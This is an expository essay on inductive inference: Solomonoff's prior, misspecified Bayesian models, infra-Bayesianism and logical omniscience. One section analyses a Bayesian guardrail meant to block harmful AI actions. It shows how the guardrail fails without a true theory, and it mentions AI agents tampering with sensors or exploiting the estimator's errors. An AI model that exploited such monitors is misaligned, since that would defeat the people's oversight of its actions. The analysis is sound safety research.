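We'd like the list to contain every computable predictor. Such a list exists, because there are only countably many programs, and a reasoner with unlimited powers could use it. But no program can produce the list, because some programs run forever without giving a prediction, and there is no general way to identify them. Putnam's argument shows more directly that a mixture of all these predictors can't be computable, since it would then be a computable learner that finds every computable pattern, which is impossible.

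Around 1970 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's idea a rigorous form by keeping the faulty programs in. In his version, a universal machine, which can run any program, is fed random bits from a fair coin. It prints bits as it goes and cannot erase them. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. Each ten-bit program that prints x contributes 2⁻¹⁰ to M(x), and each twenty-bit one contributes 2⁻²⁰, so shorter programs count for more.

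Some inputs make the machine print a few bits and then nothing more. For example, M might give 0.5 to sequences that start with 1, but only 0.2 to those that start with 10 and 0.2 to those that start with 11. The missing 0.1 is the probability of inputs that make the machine print a single 1 and then stall. Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability this way a semimeasure.

Keeping the faulty programs lets a computer approach M(x) from below. It runs all possible programs in parallel and adds the appropriate amount whenever one of them finishes printing x. The running total never falls, and it gets as close to M(x) as we like. But we can't tell how close it is at any time, since a program that is still running may yet print x.

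M is not computable. If it were, a program could print a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives probability at most 1/2. M would then give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But M would also have to give them at least the program's weight, however large t is. If the weight were 1/1024, these two bounds would contradict each other by the eleventh bit.

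Leike and Hutter worked out how far from computable the different versions of the prior are. Their classification uses limit computability, which is weaker than computability. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it eventually gets as close as we like to the right one, though the answer may get worse along the way and we have no way to tell when it is good enough. M's predictions are limit computable. Each one is a ratio, M(x followed by 1)/M(x), and our estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so the estimated ratio can go up or down.

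| Version of the prior | Probability of a finite sequence | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Approachable from below | Limit computable |
| M, rescaled at each step so that no probability is lost | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without the programs that stall | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| M without the programs that stall, rescaled | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

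The negative results in the last two rows are for particular universal machines. Removing the faulty programs makes computation harder because it requires knowing which programs will go on printing forever, and that is harder to determine than whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful, and the last two versions do not meet this standard.

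### Why the diagonal argument returns

A weaker version of Putnam's demands may be enough. M is one of the semimeasures that a program can approach from below, and it predicts nearly as well as every other member of that class. If these are all the possible methods of prediction, then M succeeds whenever any method does. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction in a similar way. He thought we can't prove that induction will work, but might be able to prove that it will work if anything does.

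Sterkenburg shows that this defence fails, because a method of prediction has to supply predictions, and a program can't approach M's predictions even from below. If a program could, we could use it to compute a sequence that M fails to learn. We would write 1s until the program confirmed that M's probability for another 1 was above 1/2, which must happen eventually because M can learn the pattern "all 1s". We would then write a 0, return to writing 1s until the program confirmed that the probability was above 1/2 again, and keep repeating these steps. The resulting sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many 0s, each of which M gives a probability below 1/2. But M learns every computable sequence, so there can be no such program.

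Putnam's construction still works if we count every limit-computable predictor, including M, as a possible method. For any such predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens however far up the hierarchy of uncomputable functions we go.

Anyone using M in practice also has to stop the approximation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so there is some computable pattern it will never learn. If no program does, we have no reason to call the procedure a method we can follow.

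A reasoner with unlimited powers avoids these problems and can learn every computable pattern. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that such a reasoner does not need Levin's construction. It could use the plain mixture of all computable probability distributions, which loses no probability. It would still assume that the world produces its data in a computable way. The statistician Mark Schervish jokingly questioned this kind of assumption, saying that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' computational limits.

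No prior, computable or not, can give positive probability to every infinite sequence of bits. At most one sequence can have a probability above 1/2, at most three can have one above 1/4, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. There are uncountably many sequences, so every prior gives nearly all of them probability 0.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so there are infinitely many universal priors, one for each universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. "Green" seems simpler to us, though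 someone whose language had a basic word for grue might think otherwise.

Suppose we have seen ten 0s. On an ordinary universal machine, the shortest program for "0s for ever" might take 20 bits, and the shortest for "ten 0s and then 1s" might take 30. The definition of a universal machine also allows a peculiar one on which these lengths are reversed. If we consider only these two programs, the first machine's prior gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0, and the second's gives the same odds that it is a 1.

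Defenders of the universal prior reply that the difference is limited and temporary. If the peculiar machine can imitate the ordinary one using a 15-bit translation program, it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs by adding 15 bits. So its prior loses at most 15 bits more than the ordinary machine's prior does. Each prior also gives positive probability to everything the other does, so if we rescale them into proper probabilities, their predictions will merge with probability 1 by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

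This reply is correct, but the translation program can be arbitrarily long if we choose a strange enough machine, so no single limit on the loss covers all machines. And for any finite body of data, some machine's prior will make absurd predictions. The problem may be worse for an agent that also acts. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, doesn't explore enough to get rid of its prior's bias.

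Neth mainly argues that defenders can't combine this reply with their usual answer to uncomputability, which is to use computable approximations. For example, we could limit how long each program may run. By Putnam's argument, any computable probability distribution gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the merging theorem no longer applies to them.

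Two computable priors can move further apart as they are updated on the same data. Suppose the first treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and the second gives credence 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to "0s for ever". After twenty 0s, the second prior's odds on "0s for ever" are about a million to one. The first still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, and gives "0s for ever" a probability of 0, which no evidence can change. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that this risk is general. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

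So defenders must choose between the uncomputable priors, which eventually agree but which nobody can use, and the approximations, which people can use but which may disagree for ever. We could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things, but then they would all miss the same computable patterns. A defender might also say that M is their real prior and that they use the approximations only to report it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

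I think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that approximations are useless.

Neth's argument removes the guarantee that two sensible approximations will agree, but they may still agree on every sequence that anyone encounters in practice. A weaker form of the loss bound also still holds. If a program can generate a list of predictors and their weights, their mixture is computable, and its loss exceeds that of any predictor i on the list by at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is that predictor's weight.

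### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The universal prior seems to follow this advice, since it favours sequences that short programs can print. It also has a proof of success. Some of Solomonoff's admirers have concluded that his theory explains why simplicity is a guide to truth.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter gives several reasons for doubt. One is that we can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length. Suppose we feed the universal machine tosses of a biased coin that lands 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a weight of about 0.35, while an equally long program of ten 0s has a weight of one in ten billion. Yet as we vary the machine, the biased coin gives exactly the same family of priors as a fair one.

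Another reason is that the proof of success never uses simplicity. It only requires every predictor on the list to have a positive weight, so it would work just as well if we gave the larger weights to complicated programs. Any predictor also favours simplicity by some standard. If we define the complexity of a sequence as −log₂ of the probability the predictor gives it, the sequences to which it gives high probability are simple by definition.

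A mixture of infinitely many predictors has to favour some over others, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. At most 1,024 predictors can have a weight of 1/1024 or more, for example, so nearly all of them must have tiny weights. Favouring short programs is convenient, and it makes the bound easy to state, since the extra loss is at most the length of the program in bits. But the mathematics doesn't show that the world is more likely to follow short programs than long ones. Sterkenburg also doubts that the universal prior is much use as an ideal for machine learning. There are infinitely many universal priors, and the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't specify which one to approximate. Any computable approximation also loses the universal prior's distinctive merit, the ability to learn every computable pattern.

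### Norton's argument that every calculus needs outside help

Putnam's theorem is about computable learners. Norton (2019), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, offers a theorem that doesn't assume computability, so it also applies to a reasoner with unlimited powers. A calculus here is any set of rules, such as probability theory, that assigns a strength of support to each proposition given each other proposition. Norton asks whether such a calculus could be complete, meaning that it fixes all the strengths without any outside judgement about what supports what.

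He takes completeness to mean that the strengths depend only on which propositions entail which. If exactly one of a list of possibilities is true, swapping the names of any two leaves all the entailments the same, so the calculus must give both the same support.

Norton also requires the strengths to approach a limit as we divide the possibilities more finely. Suppose a dart lands at random on a square board, and we want the probability that it lands inside the largest circle that fits on the board. If we divide the board into ten equal parts and count eight as inside, we get 0.8. With a hundred parts, we might count 79 and get 0.79. Further divisions bring us closer to the true value, π/4, or about 0.785. A third, more technical condition roughly requires that a small change in the number of possibilities make almost no difference when the numbers are very large.

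Norton proves that under these conditions all the strengths converge to a single value, so every proposition supports every other equally. This happens because entailment alone doesn't determine how to divide the possibilities. Two possibilities, A and B, might start with equal support. If we divide A into 99 cases and leave B alone, counting cases gives A a strength of 99/100. If we divide B instead, A gets 1/100. A calculus based only on entailment provides no grounds for choosing between these divisions, so it can give a stable answer only by treating 99 cases out of 100 the same as 1 out of 100.

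Real applications avoid this result by adding assumptions from outside the calculation. For example, we might stipulate that the six faces of a die are equally likely and that further divisions don't matter. Norton puts Solomonoff's prior in the same category, because it assumes a world in which we should favour hypotheses with short programs. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs its own support. We could try to support it with a second calculation, but the theorem would also apply to the two calculations combined.

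One could reply that some ways of dividing the possibilities are more natural than others. Norton answers that we need inductive reasons to think so, and these again come from outside the calculus. A more basic reply is that Norton's definition of completeness is very strict. Few people now believe that entailment alone determines how strongly evidence supports a theory. Even Carnap, in a paper published in 1971, after his death, held that the axioms of inductive logic guide the choice of a prior without fully determining it.

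Subjective Bayesians instead reply that each person may choose their own prior. A freely chosen prior need not treat A and B alike, so the theorem doesn't apply. Norton objects that the resulting probabilities mix evidence with opinion, since an extreme enough prior can outweigh any given finite amount of evidence.

This objection matters if we want probabilities to measure only support from the evidence, but subjective Bayesians never claimed that they do. Savage, whom Neth quotes, admitted that his theory does not guarantee agreement even among honest people who communicate freely. He wrote that this incompleteness "does not distress me", because he thought some real disagreements involve no dishonesty, faulty reasoning or failure to communicate.

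## From 1966: what happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable pattern, so any reasoner that a machine could imitate rules out something that might be true. The convergence theorems give such a reasoner little assurance, because they assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space or can be approximated arbitrarily closely by hypotheses in it. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where the posterior concentrates in that case.

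### The closest falsehood

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior narrows to a particular set of hypotheses. This set contains only the truth if the model is right, but it may contain several hypotheses if the model is wrong, and then the posterior need not settle on any one of them.

This set generally consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence, which Schwartz also used, measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth does. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many dimensions and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates around the closest hypotheses.

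Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, and the reasoner considers only 0.3 and 0.8, with equal credence in each. The divergence of 0.8 from the truth is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105. The divergence of 0.3 is about 0.192. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are

(0.8/0.3)^60 × (0.2/0.7)^40,

or about 6,200 to 1. The reasoner now has credence 0.9998 in a false hypothesis. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are above 10^37 to 1. More data only make the reasoner more certain.

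If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. A surplus of ten heads, which is ordinary after 100 tosses, gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7. Later, a surplus of ten tails will give the same odds for 0.3, and the credences will keep swinging forever. Doob's argument about the trader doesn't rule this out, because it uses the reasoner's own probabilities, which are wrong here.

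The "closest" hypothesis is also not always the most useful. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.99, and the hypotheses are "always heads" and "fair coin". "Always heads" has infinite divergence from the truth because it gives tails zero probability. The first tail rules it out, and the reasoner becomes certain that the coin is fair. From then on it forecasts heads with probability 0.5, although "always heads" would be right on about 99% of tosses.

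Misspecification can make the reasoner's margin of error wrong even when its best guess is sound. Suppose a scientist averages 100 measurements and assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, the scientist's 95% interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the average. But the average typically misses the true value by about 0.2, so the interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. Jewson (2026) reviews the general theory behind such failures in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and notes that more data usually reduce the effect of a poor prior but generally don't fix a poor model.

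Jewson also describes a defence of Bayesian updating that doesn't need a true hypothesis. In this defence, an agent chooses new credences by minimising the sum of two penalties, one for how badly the hypotheses it favours predict the data and one for how far it has moved from its prior. If the first is the average negative log-likelihood and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is exactly the credences that conditionalization gives. So a Bayesian can use the rule without claiming that the model is true. But the defence works only if these are the right penalties, and someone who cares little about rare outcomes may prefer another measure of fit. Jewson reviews several, and they can lead to different hypotheses when the model is wrong.

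### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case where Bayesian updating moves away from an excellent approximation contained in the model. Misspecification can therefore do harm even when the model contains a good approximation, although Berk's result could suggest that it is mostly harmless in that situation.

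The task is regression, which means predicting a number Y from other numbers X₁, X₂ and so on. The reasoner considers 51 models. Model p treats Y as a weighted sum of a constant and the first p of the X's, plus random noise with the same spread everywhere. In the simulated data, Y is 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise, so Model 4 has the right formula. But each data point has a 50% chance of being "easy", which means that every X and Y is exactly 0. Easy points have no noise, so the only false assumption is that the noise has the same spread everywhere.

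The posterior favours models with far too many terms, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line. Its predictions are poor, and it underestimates the size of its errors. It recovers with enough data, but this takes much longer when the largest model has 100 terms instead of 50. When the noise really is uniform, standard Bayesian updating does very well, and the extra models make almost no difference.

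The trouble arises because a mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, giving weight 0.4 to the hypothesis 0.3 and weight 0.6 to the hypothesis 0.8 gives a forecast of exactly 0.6. In that example the posterior soon concentrates on one hypothesis. In the regression there are many more hypotheses to combine, and the posterior settles on a mixture whose forecasts are very precise at the easy points and much vaguer elsewhere. No single hypothesis can do that, because each assumes a constant spread. The mixture therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the best single hypothesis, even though most of its weight is on hypotheses that predict Y badly.

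Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 observations had a probability below e^-30, or about one in 10 trillion, under the reasoner's own prior, which would make a person who saw that number suspect the model.

Their repair is to give the data less influence. The new posterior is proportional to

prior × likelihood^η,

where η is a number called the learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary updating, and setting it to 0 means never learning anything. In the coin example with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.8, a learning rate of 1/2 reduces the odds from 6,200 to 1 to about 79 to 1. In the measurement example, a learning rate of 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and restores its 95% coverage.

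Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods doesn't work, because they reward the same blending that caused the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation, on average. It then picks the value with the best total score. Blending hypotheses can't improve this score, so the method favours learning rates at which the individual hypotheses predict well.

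SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard updating when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as many data points to reach a given accuracy with the wrong model as with the right one, as we should expect when half of the points carry almost no information.

This evidence comes from simulations that Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose to make Bayes look bad, and they haven't proved that the failure would persist forever with infinitely many models. They report that it still occurs, on a smaller scale, when the easy points have a little noise and are placed elsewhere. The failure isn't limited to Bayesian methods, since Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), an earlier and longer report with the same title, found that cross-validation and other standard ways of choosing a model also had serious problems with these data.

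Changing the learning rate does not solve every problem of misspecification. In the coin example, any fixed rate above 0 still leads to certainty that the chance of heads is 0.8, though a lower rate delays it. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplement to their paper that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems of misspecification. Researchers have since proposed many other ways to choose the rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method dealt with severe misspecification in every case. Still, the results weaken the claim that conditionalization is always the best response to evidence. The accuracy argument for conditionalization uses expected accuracy calculated from the reasoner's own credences, which here give the truth no weight.

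### Checking the model from outside

Statisticians usually deal with a wrong model by noticing that it is wrong and changing it. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that this step is essential to good Bayesian work and that Bayesian updating doesn't supply it.

A common check is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real data. In the coin example, the reasoner is almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.8. If that were true, the probability of getting 60 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would be less than four in a million. This is good reason to doubt the model, but the posterior doesn't reflect it, because the only other hypothesis predicts the data even worse.

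Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their study of how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in each. When they plotted the model's curves against the survey results, the curves fit poorly. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. They write that every model used in their field is false, and that a moderate amount of data would be enough to reject it.

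They describe the situation as a "principal-agent problem", a term from economics for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests. The agent here is an imaginary Bayesian who has a fixed list of hypotheses and is certain that one of them is exactly right. The principal is the scientist, who set up the list but doesn't believe that any hypothesis on it is exactly right.

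A Bayesian can answer that model checking is an implicit comparison of hypotheses. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable, whatever the coin, so low probability alone can't count against a model. Sixty heads look suspicious because we can easily think of another hypothesis, that the chance of heads is about 0.6, which would have predicted them better. An ideal reasoner would have included that hypothesis from the start and needed no separate check.

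This is right about a reasoner with unlimited powers, at least if its prior can cover the truth. It doesn't help Gelman and Shalizi much, because they found the better voting model only after seeing in the graphs what was wrong with the old one. People can't compare hypotheses they haven't thought of. But checking finds only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Counting heads, for example, wouldn't reveal that a coin landed heads and tails in strict alternation.

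### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet that might be responsible. The right explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, and no astronomer in 1859 could have assigned it a prior.

The usual Bayesian remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", which is true if all the named hypotheses are false. This makes the list complete, so the reasoner no longer starts out certain of a falsehood. But Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, and it is hard to say how probable Mercury's extra motion was if the true theory was one nobody had thought of.

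In the coin example, the posterior depends heavily on what "something else" means. Suppose the reasoner gives credence 0.45 to each of two chances of heads, 0.3 and 0.8, and 0.10 to "something else". If "something else" means that every other chance of heads is equally likely, 60 heads in 100 tosses raise the credence in it to about 0.999. If it means a chance above 0.9, the same tosses reduce that credence to almost zero. Either way, the reasoner has replaced the catch-all with a definite hypothesis that excludes other possibilities, such as tosses that influence one another. Without such a hypothesis, the reasoner can't calculate the posterior or use the catch-all to forecast the next toss.

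Conditionalization covers learning that a listed hypothesis is false, but not adding a new hypothesis to the list when somebody thinks of one. A natural rule is to take the new hypothesis's credence out of the catch-all and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. But this rule doesn't determine how much credence to take, and the new hypothesis may have been invented to fit evidence that the reasoner has already used.

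A more modest approach is to treat every posterior as conditional on the list of hypotheses. The reasoner's 0.9998 is then its credence that the chance is 0.8, given that the chance is either 0.3 or 0.8. This is an accurate way to report the calculation, but anyone who has to bet on the next toss needs an unconditional probability.

### Sets of distributions in place of one

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant to work without a complete description of the world. It represents a belief as a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every blend of its members. The agent judges each action by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that action, then chooses the action for which this expected reward is highest.

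Suppose the agent's set contains every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.8. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $30 to it, because the worst case for that ticket is a 0.3 chance of heads. A ticket that pays $100 on tails is worth $20, because the worst case for that one is a 0.8 chance of heads. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses bets of this kind to introduce the rule. A Bayesian's prices for the two tickets would add up to $100, but the cautious agent's add up to $50. If someone offers it the tickets one at a time for $40 each, it refuses both. It would accept both if it considered them together, because the pair costs $80 and is certain to pay $100.

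Credal sets let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, every second bit in a sequence might be 1, while the others come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits. If it is right about every second bit but badly wrong about the rest, it can end up with a lower posterior probability than a hypothesis that gives every bit an even chance of being 0 or 1, and the agent then stops using the pattern it had found. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions on which every second bit is 1, so the values of the other bits never count against it. Realizability now requires only that the truth lie inside one of the agent's sets. This is a much weaker condition, though the truth can still lie outside all of them.

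Most theorems in this field are about regret, the amount by which an agent's total reward falls short of some standard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a credal set that the agent must learn. The standard for regret here is the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also covers decisions made in several steps, where a belief may constrain the results of one recommended action and leave the results of all other actions open.

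An agent can meet this standard while missing a large gain. Suppose the true hypothesis is that one machine pays out with a chance of exactly 0.5, and another with a chance between 0.4 and 0.9. The worst-case rule chooses the first. Even if the second machine's chance is actually 0.9, an agent that sticks with the first has no regret by this measure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a loss would be compared with a missed gain. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage on the measure the theory was designed for.

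A credal set that is too wide also prevents learning. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses this objection to sets of priors. If the agent allows every possible prior, the lower and upper bounds on its posterior stay at 0 and 1 whatever it observes, because some prior is always extreme enough to outweigh the evidence. In the coin example, suppose the agent allows only priors for 0.8 between 0.01 and 0.99. After the 100 tosses, its posteriors for 0.8 run from about 0.984 to almost 1. The agent can now learn, but all its posteriors favour a false hypothesis. Allowing a range of priors over two false hypotheses does not help unless the agent also considers a true one.

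### A safety guarantee that depends on realizability

Some proposals for making AI systems safe rely directly on the truth being among the hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If one of the plausible theories is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct one, even if we don't know which theory is correct.

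The mathematics assumes a countable list of theories, one of which is true and has positive prior weight. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of the credence in it never rises on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1/20. If the truth starts with credence 0.01, then with probability at least 95% its credence never falls below 0.0005.

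The guardrail keeps every theory that holds at least a share α of the combined credence of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let δ be the risk of failure we are willing to accept. If α is less than δ times the prior credence in the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

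In the example δ is 0.05, so α has to be below 0.0005. The bound doesn't require independent observations. When the observations are independent and the theories make different predictions, a simpler rule is to use the theory for which posterior credence times probability of harm is highest. Bengio and colleagues prove that this theory's estimate is eventually high enough, but they don't say how many observations that takes.

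They tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines, in which the player wants high rewards but any reward above a threshold makes the machine explode. With a very small α, the guardrail based on the bound prevented nearly all explosions by forbidding nearly every action. With α close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions. With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the estimates of harm over the posterior. The true theory was always on the player's list, so the game didn't test what happens when it is missing.

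Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, tails counts as harm, and the theories are again that the chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.8, with equal credence. At first the guardrail keeps both theories and bounds the probability of harm at 0.7, which is safe because the true probability is 0.4. After the 100 tosses, the credence of the theory with chance 0.3 has fallen to 0.00016, so with α at 0.02 the guardrail drops it. The bound falls to 0.2, which is too low. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, their convergence result still holds without a true theory if we replace the truth with the theories closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest theory can still underestimate harm, as the theory with chance 0.8 does here.

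Even when the truth is among the hypotheses, the data may not distinguish it from a false one. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system's sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well and their relative credence never changes, as with the nickel and the dime. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt at it.

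They also warn that the guardrail may be too cautious to be useful, that the posteriors are hard to compute, and that a neural network estimating them will make mistakes that an AI agent could learn to exploit. So having the truth among its hypotheses would not be enough for a reasoner that could be built in practice.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a broader plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems or help researchers build more capable ones safely. To keep it from developing goals, its designers might use a training objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world, or ask it only about hypothetical situations. These precautions don't supply a theory that the system lacks, so its warnings could still be too weak for the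 same reason as the coin guardrail's.

Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories, much as a person considering a risky decision imagines a few ways it could go wrong without modelling everything else. The prior might then not need to give positive weight to a model that is correct about the whole world. They leave this as an open problem.

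## From 1967: uncertainty about logic and mathematics

Someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π can list all ten hypotheses, unlike astronomers in 1859, who couldn't give general relativity a prior because nobody had thought of it. One of the ten is certainly true, and finding out which takes calculation rather than evidence. In 1967 Leonard Savage listed this case among the difficulties in his own theory of personal probability. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

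The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's question the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He saw that the difficulty was completely general, because the theory requires people to act on every logical implication of what they know.

This requirement follows directly from the axioms, as does the requirement of certainty about logical truths. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, so the credence in B can't be lower than the credence in A. Logically equivalent propositions must therefore have the same credence, even if nobody has discovered the equivalence.

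Suppose the bettor gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, and the digit is 7. The credences sum to 1 and look coherent, but "the digit is 7" follows from basic arithmetic and the definition of π, so coherence requires anyone certain of those to be certain of it too. If the bettor sells for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7, they lose $90 in every possibility, as in a Dutch book. Their credences also have a squared penalty of 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 in every possibility, whereas giving 7 a credence of 1 and every other digit 0 would have no penalty.

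So the usual arguments do imply that the bettor should be certain of 7, but the bettor can't follow this advice without doing the calculation. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that the accuracy argument rests on confusing accuracy with rationality. Full confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem is accurate, but it isn't rational for someone who knows of no proof.

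Hacking proposed weakening the axioms. He called a proposition personally possible for someone who doesn't know that it is false. Under these weaker axioms, you must be certain of a logical truth only if you know that it is one, and your credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of your credences in A and in B only if you know that A and B exclude each other. All ten digits are personally possible for the bettor, so the bettor can give each a credence of 0.1.

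This permits too much, because a person need not respect even the most trivial entailment. Hacking suggested that betting could still constrain people if the bookmaker knew no more logic than they did. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that anyone who hadn't noticed their own incoherence would then count as rational.

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and applied the idea to chess. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, but a player might put the probability at 0.6 at first glance, 0.3 after noticing a defence and 1 after finding a forced mate, all without observing anything new. This describes thinking realistically, but it doesn't specify how much each step should change the probability.

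### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour showed that logical omniscience also causes trouble in empirical science. Scientists often argue for a new theory from facts they have known for years. Newton used Kepler's laws to argue for universal gravitation, and in 1915 Einstein used the extra turning of Mercury's orbit to argue for general relativity. Let E be that extra motion and H be general relativity. Einstein was already certain of E, so

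Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E) = Cr(H) / 1 = Cr(H).

By this calculation, Mercury's motion did not support Einstein's theory. But Einstein wrote that he had heart palpitations when he found that the theory accounted for the motion.

Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* (2003), denies that there is a problem and claims that Glymour made an elementary error. Another possible answer is that E supports H because learning E would have raised the credence in H if E hadn't already been known. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thinks some version of this answer can explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for people who accepted the theory long ago. But he thinks it can't explain Einstein's case, because Einstein's confidence actually rose.

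Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that H entails E. A logically omniscient reasoner could never discover this, because it would know everything a theory entails as soon as it considered the theory. Its first credence in H would already reflect the evidence from Mercury. Similarly, a person who builds a theory specifically to fit a known fact has already taken that fact into account, and shouldn't become more confident on finding that the theory fits.

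Garber also found it absurd to treat logical ignorance as a failure of rationality when ignorance of ordinary facts isn't one. Someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million seems no less rational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

He considered a solution similar to Good's evolving probabilities. A reasoner who discovered that H entails E would set Cr(E | H) to 1 and make any other changes needed to restore coherence. But there are many ways to restore coherence, and some would lower the credence in H.

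Garber's own solution treats "H entails E" as a basic sentence with no logical structure, like "it is raining". The axioms then allow it a credence below 1, and the reasoner can conditionalize on it. Suppose Einstein starts with credence 0.3 in his theory and 0.4 that it entails Mercury's motion. He thinks that if the theory is true, the probability of the entailment is 0.8, because a true theory of gravity should account for the orbit and a false one would probably get it wrong. When he discovers the entailment, his credence in the theory becomes

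Cr(H | H entails E) = 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.6.

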